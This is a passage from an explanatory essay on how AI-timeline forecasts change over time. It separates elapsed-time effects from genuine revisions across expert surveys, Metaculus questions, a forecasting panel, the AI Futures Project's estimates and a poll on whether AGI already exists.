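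The survey's narrower tasks show the same pattern on a smaller scale. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved one year earlier on average. The surveys were fourteen months apart, so under a constant hazard each date would have moved fourteen months later. Relative to that baseline, the average revision was a little over two years earlier, about twice the visible change. Eleven of the 32 dates moved later, but some of them may have moved by less than fourteen months, which would also count as a revision toward an earlier date.

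### When the curve is too flat to split

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for the full automation of occupations moved from 2138 to 2164, and the date for a 10% chance from 2036 to 2050. These later dates may not mean that researchers had grown more pessimistic about how soon jobs could be automated.

About 3% of the probability in the 2016 forecast had lapsed by 2022. If the hazard rate stayed at its average between the 10% and 50% dates, this lapse would move the median about six years later, leaving 20 years of the shift as revision. But the occupations curve flattens far more after its median than the HLMI curve does. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 forecast, the occupations curve reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843, and its hazard rate after the median is less than a sixth of what it was before. If the 2016 curve was equally flat, the lapsed 3% could have moved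 the median by as much as 36 years, which is more than the observed shift. With a curve this flat, the median date is very weak evidence of whether opinions changed.

In the next survey, the date was 2116, 48 years earlier, a change that elapsed time can't explain. The change was statistically significant among people who answered the fixed-probabilities form (p = 0.0052). Fewer people answered about occupations than about HLMI (97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022), so the 2022 date may also have been unusually late by chance.

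### Did opinions change, or only the sample?

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published, so each survey draws a new sample. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the previous year. In 2023 it wrote to authors from six venues. If researchers at the added venues expected HLMI sooner, the forecast date would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

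Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample, so the added venues can't account for much of the 13 years. An influx of enthusiasts after ChatGPT is also unlikely to explain the change. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the people surveyed in 2023 had published during 2022, so nearly all of them were already in the field.

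Different kinds of people may have chosen to answer each survey. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views, and checks for response bias found no large bias. But it is easier to check for differences in career or country than in unstated opinions about HLMI. Still, to explain a 13-year shift, the mix of respondents would have to change a lot within fourteen months, and during that time GPT-4 and several rival systems had given researchers an obvious reason to revise their forecasts.

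The mix of question forms can't explain the change either. The fixed-years group, which gives later dates, gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022. Even if the 2023 survey had used only the fixed-years form, the forecast date would have been earlier than in the combined 2022 forecast.

The wording of the HLMI question stayed nearly the same, but according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers changed the order and flow of the questions. This could have affected the forecasts, since earlier questions can influence later answers, though the organisers don't report testing it.

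A further problem with fixed-years questions is that their deadlines move with each survey, which affects raw answers more than fitted curves. The questions ask about 10, 20 and 40 years from the survey date, which meant 2026, 2036 and 2056 in the 2016 survey and 2032, 2042 and 2062 in the 2022 survey. Someone who answered 10% to the ten-year question both times would have moved their forecast six years later, from 10% by 2026 to 10% by 2032. Organisers could avoid this by asking about the same few calendar years, such as 2040 and 2060, in every survey.

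The 2024 survey is also hard to compare with the previous one. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% the year before, and that the organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake. The organisers also think they reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences that supply the sample. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, as seems likely, their growing absence would push the survey's date later, and the five-year move earlier would understate the change in opinion across the field.

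### Forty-nine people asked twice

The 2019 survey of earlier respondents avoids the effect of a new sample. Its organisers wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave usable answers that could be matched to their earlier ones, with the same form of the question both times. *Forecasting AI Progress* also reports answers from a new sample surveyed at the same time. The table gives estimates of the effect of elapsed time for both groups, based on the 2016 curve.

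| Group | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2019 | Shift expected from elapsed time | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people, same definition | 2062 | 2076 | 2 to 5 years later | 9 to 12 years later |
| New people, easier definition | 2058 | 2060 | 2 to 5 years later | 0 to 3 years earlier |

The 49 people who answered twice seem to have become noticeably more pessimistic. But the change was not statistically significant, and a few large changes can move the median of such a small group by many years. Researchers with first degrees from Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were less likely to answer again. Their absence would make the group's dates later in both years, but it can't explain a change between the same people's two sets of answers.

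The 49 forecast HLMI, as they had in 2016, but the new sample forecast when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That should happen sooner than HLMI, so the new sample would have given a date later than 2060 for HLMI, unless the change of definition made little difference to what people imagined. If the easier definition took ten years off their answers, for example, they would have said 2070 for HLMI, which is closer to the 49's date than to the 2016 sample's.

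Such changes are easy to miss because writers often use one name for several definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes HLMI as being able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The review attaches this description to dates from the surveys by Grace and colleagues, which used a much harder standard, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

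Opinions about particular abilities changed much more between 2016 and 2019 than opinions about HLMI did. Researchers in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059, while those in 2019 gave it the same chance by 2034. The first large language models had appeared in between. A 25-year revision for bestsellers is compatible with no clear revision for HLMI, because HLMI requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on whichever ability people expect to take longest.

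### A question that slipped faster than the calendar

Metaculus has a question about when "weakly general AI" will arrive. On August 31, 2025, the forecasters' median date was in April 2027. On July 26, 2026, it was in August 2028. Over those 329 days, the median date moved 492 days later, so the median wait grew from about 20 months to 25.

Much more of the probability lapsed here than in the researchers' surveys. If the hazard is constant and the median is 20 months away, the event has a 32% chance of happening within those 329 days. The split therefore depends heavily on the assumed hazard.

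| Hazard rate after August 2025 | Shift expected from elapsed time | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rising in proportion to elapsed time | 85 days later | 407 days later |
| Constant | 329 days later | 163 days later |
| Falling slowly (elapsed time to the power −0.2) | 492 days later | none |

The forecasters could have produced the whole slip without changing their minds if they expected a slowly falling hazard or were uncertain about a constant rate. Under the gamma formula, a forecaster with a = 1.7 and b = 3.3 years starts with a median date 20 months away and moves it about one and a half days later for each day that passes without the event.

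But a falling hazard is an odd assumption for a technology that keeps improving. Most people who expect weakly general AI within two years expect it because they think systems are approaching the required level, which implies a rising hazard. If the hazard is rising, elapsed time explains less than three months of the slip, and the forecasters revised their date by more than a year. Old predictions would make the real revision even larger, because forecasters who never return to a question hold back the median.

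Metaculus also asks when someone will announce the "first general AI system", a more demanding event with a later median date. If the hazard is rising, elapsed time should move this median less. For a median seven years away, 329 days without the event would add about three weeks, compared with twelve weeks for weakly general AI. If the hazard is constant, both medians would move later by the full 329 days. So if the two medians moved later by the same amount, forecasters who expect a rising hazard would have revised the more distant one more.

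### A panel with a fixed date

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's impact on society would be in 2040, on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

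The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The same people answered about the same calendar year, so neither a new sample nor a moving deadline can explain the rise.

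Time decay should have lowered the forecasts slightly. A technology that has transformed society by 2035 will probably still count as transformative in 2040, so the question works much like one with a deadline. Someone who gave a 70% chance of level 8 or higher and assumed a constant hazard should have lowered it to about 68% after nine months in which AI didn't reach that level. The panel raised its forecasts instead, so the genuine revision was a little larger than the published change.

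About three quarters of individuals ended within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The averages therefore reflect a modest excess of rises over falls. People who dropped out of the panel might have changed differently, but following the same people still gives better evidence of genuine revision than surveying different people each time.

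In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute doesn't present this as a repeat of an earlier question, so there is no change to analyze yet. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens at all gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. The conditional date of 2050 isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 2042, which combines answers from people who may have allowed for "never".

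If the panel answers again a year later, elapsed time alone should move its 2050 date about six months later, assuming a constant hazard up to 2039. The shift would be smaller if the experts think AGI is very unlikely in the next few years. If the panel still answered 2050, it would therefore have revised its forecast slightly earlier.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects to how the institute reported answers to its scenario question. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, but it reported the average answer as a probability, so the experts' average of 23% for rapid progress became a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute has since corrected the wording. The panel's percentages don't follow the rules for deadline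 forecasts, because someone certain that 23 in every 100 panelists will choose "rapid" can give the same answer until the last day of 2030.

### The AI Futures Project

Single forecasters and small teams avoid the problem of changing samples, and they often give reasons for their revisions. Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly surpass humans. From 2022 until January 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027.

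A median that stays at 2027 for about three years can reflect a change of opinion. If Kokotajlo's opinion had not changed, his median should have moved three years later under a constant hazard, or about ten months later if it was five years away in 2022 and the hazard rose in proportion to the elapsed time. So either he had come to expect faster AI progress, or he had always placed most of the probability close to 2027.

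In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He thought a slowdown in pretraining had probably made him more receptive to it. By August his median was the end of 2029. It had moved back at least a year in six months, and a constant hazard would explain only six months of that. Most of the change must have been revision, unless his hazard was falling steeply.

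Comparisons with *AI 2027* often go wrong because the scenario follows the most likely year, not the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 partly because he still thought it the single most likely year. Longterm Wiki summarises a later clarification in which the project complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared his old most likely year with his new median, which overstated the change by about a year.

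When a year passes without the event, the median moves later, but the most likely year stays the same until that year has passed, because every remaining year's probability grows by the same factor. A forecaster whose view had not changed could correctly say "most likely 2027" in both 2025 and 2026 while their median moved from 2028 to 2029.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, which had come out eight months earlier. A constant hazard would account for only about eight months of this difference. The project attributes much of it to lower expectations about how far AI would speed up AI research before coding is fully automated. This is a genuine revision, but it came from rethinking an assumption as well as from watching events. Correcting a mistake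 in an earlier calculation can also change a forecast, even if the world has gone exactly as expected.

The project's forecasts then moved the other way, and in mid-2026 it said its timelines had become slightly shorter. "Shorter timelines" can mean that the forecast date is earlier, which always involves revision. It can also mean only that the remaining wait is shorter, which can happen without revision if the hazard rises over time.

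*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November 2026. According to the update's title, the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "After All". If that date is earlier than the project's previous median for the same event, the passage of time can't explain the change. However, an intelligence explosion, AGI and the full automation of coding are different milestones, so their dates can't simply be combined into one series.

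The project also ran an open forecasting survey in 2025, in which the median date for HLMI was 2030. That is 12 years earlier than the researchers' date of 2042, from about a year before, but none of the difference need come from anyone changing their mind. The two groups were different, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The researchers' definition also includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper.

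### Has it already happened?

All these calculations assume everyone agrees that the event hasn't happened yet, which is no longer true of AGI. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the outlet Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

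The 22.3% is based on only 103 answers, so its margin of error is about eight points, and the people who replied may not represent the field. The definition was also fairly easy to meet. It required a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. A researcher could reasonably say that such a system exists and still expect HLMI in 2042. In the same poll, only 5.9% said that superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts in many fields, already exists.

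A poll organiser who asks when AGI will arrive now has to decide how to count people who think it already has. In the Cybernews poll, the median wait is about two and a half years if those people are counted as a wait of zero, and a little over four years if they are left out because they gave no future date. Both figures assume that answers in the three-to-five-year group are spread evenly from two to five years. As more people come to think that AGI exists, leaving them out would remove more of those with the shortest timelines, so the published date could move later even as opinion moved earlier.

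Time decay also becomes hard to interpret when people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. For example, a hundred people might all give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by a certain deadline. A year later, 22 of them think it has arrived and say 100%, while the other 78 think it hasn't and have lowered their forecasts to 20%. The average has risen from 30% to 37.6%, although most forecasts fell. Applying the usual formula to the average would show a large upward revision. Reporting the share who think AGI has arrived, and applying the formula only to the others, would be more informative.

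Grace and colleagues kept all 32 tasks from 2016 in their later surveys, whether or not they thought AI could already do them. A respondent who believes a task is still years away may disagree with the researchers about what AI can do today, or may have a stricter standard for what counts as doing the task. A later forecast date for such a task could therefore reflect a stricter standard instead of slower expected progress.

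The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panel agrees that it exists. This rule avoids an endless dispute, but it also changes what people are forecasting, because the outcome depends on the panel's opinion. If only 22% of the panel agreed that AGI existed under the panel's own definition, the same share as in the Cybernews poll, the answer would still be no. It could later become yes without any new system if enough panelists changed their minds about existing ones.
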